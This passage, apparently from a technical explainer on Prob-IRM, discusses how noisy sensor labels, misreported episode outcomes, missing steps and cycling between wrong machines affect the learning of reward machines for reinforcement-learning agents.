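The handcrafted machine is exact for true labels, but the agent runs it on uncertain ones. At a confidence of 0.8, the coffee sensor has nearly a 40% chance of at least one false detection in 100 steps. One false detection raises the belief in "has coffee" to 0.8. If the agent then passes through the office and the office sensor fires, the belief in success reaches 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, which is above the limit of 0.5, so the episode ends even though the agent has no coffee.

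The learned machines prevented some of these false endings, which made the policy easier to learn. ILASP selected the machines for how well they fit noisy sampled traces, so it could favour transitions that noise seldom triggers.

The handcrafted machine is therefore the best choice for a tracker with correct beliefs, but not necessarily for IBU. The learned machine might lose its advantage if the tracker handled false detections better. A machine that compensates for one set of sensors' errors may also work badly with another set, and it describes the task less reliably for a person reading it.

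### What the learner needs to know

Prob-IRM tolerates wrong labels but requires each episode's outcome to be reported correctly. A single misreported outcome puts all ten samples from that episode into the wrong class.

False reports of success do the most harm when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and the judge also reports success in 1% of the failed episodes. About half of the goal traces are then false. Dividing by the class size makes this worse, because it gives the small goal class as much influence as the other classes.

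The method also needs a fixed list of propositions and a detector that gives a probability for each. It handles only tasks with a reward of 1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 otherwise. But unlike the map in *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, it does not need places to keep their labels between episodes, so it can work with moving balls.

### Steps missing from the machine

A learner that favours small machines can leave out a necessary step. Parac and colleagues describe a coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only after visiting the coffee machine. Every trace that reaches the office therefore ends in success, so a machine with a single transition on "office" fits all the traces and is smaller than the correct one. ISA would learn the same machine even from perfect labels.

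The short machine gives correct rewards as long as the building stays the same. But it does not reward the agent for fetching coffee, and if somebody opened another way into the office, it would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

Noise can help here. If the office sensor fires by mistake before the agent has coffee, the trace {office} is recorded as incomplete and counts as evidence against the shortcut. Hasanbeig, Jeppu and colleagues (2024) used a more dependable remedy, generating sequences that the machine accepts but the environment cannot produce and adding them as counterexamples. The user has to choose a maximum length for these sequences, and the right length depends on the task.

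### Relearning in circles

Because Prob-IRM can ignore examples, it loses ISA's guarantee of reaching a correct machine. Even with perfect labels, it can switch forever between two wrong machines. Parac and colleagues show this with a task where the agent succeeds by visiting either A or B. Each transition in the machine carries a penalty of 6, and the weights of all examples total 10.

The agent first visits A, and ILASP learns a machine with one arrow, for A. After one visit to each place, both traces have a weight of 5. The machine for A ignores B and scores 6 + 5 = 11, while the correct machine, with two arrows, scores 12. Lower scores are better, so the agent keeps the machine for A. After a second visit to B, the weights are about 3 for A and 7 for B. The machine for A now scores 13, the correct one 12 and a machine with an arrow only for B 9, so ILASP switches to the machine for B.

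If the agent then keeps visiting whichever place its machine ignores, the switching continues:

| Machine number | Accepts only | Visits to A | Visits to B | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 0 | 10 | – |
| 2 | B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 10 | B | 15 | 19 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | B | 1.24 billion | 1.52 billion | 4 | 6 |

The weights are whole numbers, so in the long run a switch requires the ignored place to get about 11/9 times as many visits as the other. The number of episodes between switches therefore grows exponentially, and getting from the 99th machine to the 100th takes about 500 million episodes. A trained agent also tends to repeat one route, which makes such a sequence of visits even less likely.

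The more practical problem is that the learner never selects the correct machine. The less frequent trace has a weight of at most 5, which is less than the penalty for adding its arrow. An unlimited total weight would prevent this, but the learner would then have to fit every trace, and Prob-IRM would become ISA again. With a total weight of 3,200, the learner would add the second arrow, despite its penalty of 6, once visits to B account for more than about 0.2% of the weight.
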